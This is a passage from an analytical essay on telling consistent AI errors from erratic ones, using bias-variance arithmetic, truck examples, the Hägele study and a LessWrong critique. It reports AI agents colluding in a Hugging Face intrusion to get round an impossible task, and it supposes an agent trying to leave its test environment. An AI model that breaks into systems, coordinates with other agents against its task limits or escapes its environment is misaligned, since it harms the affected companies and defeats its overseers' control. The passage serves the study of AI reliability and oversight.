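|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Erratic | −10, 10, −10, 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Mixed | −2, 14, −2, 14 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |

All three have the same total error. An engineer could correct the first by moving its stopping point back ten metres, but that kind of adjustment wouldn't help the second.

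Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questionnaires about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were often equally or less coherent. They infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal.

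A critique on the forum LessWrong argued that the paper overstates its case, because larger models were more coherent in most of its experiments. The measure is also easy to misread because it is a share of the error, not an amount. Suppose engineers improve the mixed truck so that it stops at −2, 6, −2 and 6. Its squared bias falls from 36 to 4 and its variance from 64 to 16, but its incoherence rises from 64 to 80 percent.

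The conclusion about goals also does not follow directly from the measurements. An agent with the goal of leaving its test environment might try a different route every time, so researchers comparing its actions would find high variance even though its goal stayed the same. This is the earlier distinction between predicting a machine's actions and predicting its outcomes, and a measure of incoherence can give opposite results depending on which it scores.

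How consistent agents appear also depends on which ones are counted, as the Hugging Face intrusion shows. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 700 took part, so across the whole test the behaviour would have looked rare and erratic. But the models behaved very consistently when they had an impossible task and many other agents were working on a way round it. Of the 533 agents active in the message exchange while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined in.

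These agents were also influencing one another, which makes averaging, the usual remedy for erratic error, less effective. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to a quarter, so the erratic truck's total error would fall from 100 to 25, while the consistent truck's would stay at 100. The benefit is much smaller when agents copy one another's mistakes. Many actions can't be averaged at all. If an agent breaks into a company's database in one run, four runs in which it doesn't will not undo the break-in.

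Roff and Danks would have an operator base her trust on the reasons for a machine's actions, but there is little to learn if its errors are erratic and it does something different each time for no stable reason. She can still use a long enough record to estimate how often it fails, and she can give it work where she can check or reverse a bad result.

A consistent error is easier to manage than an inconsistent one once the operator has found it, because she can keep the machine away from the conditions that trigger it. Until then it is more dangerous, because it can go unnoticed across a whole fleet, as the International Date Line software flaw did in the F-22s.

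She can begin to tell the two apart by rerunning the same case. If the truck's software chooses the farm track in ten out of ten simulations with the same inputs, the turn wasn't random, and engineers can change one input at a time until the truck stops making it. If the software chooses the track only once in ten, they will need many more runs to learn anything.
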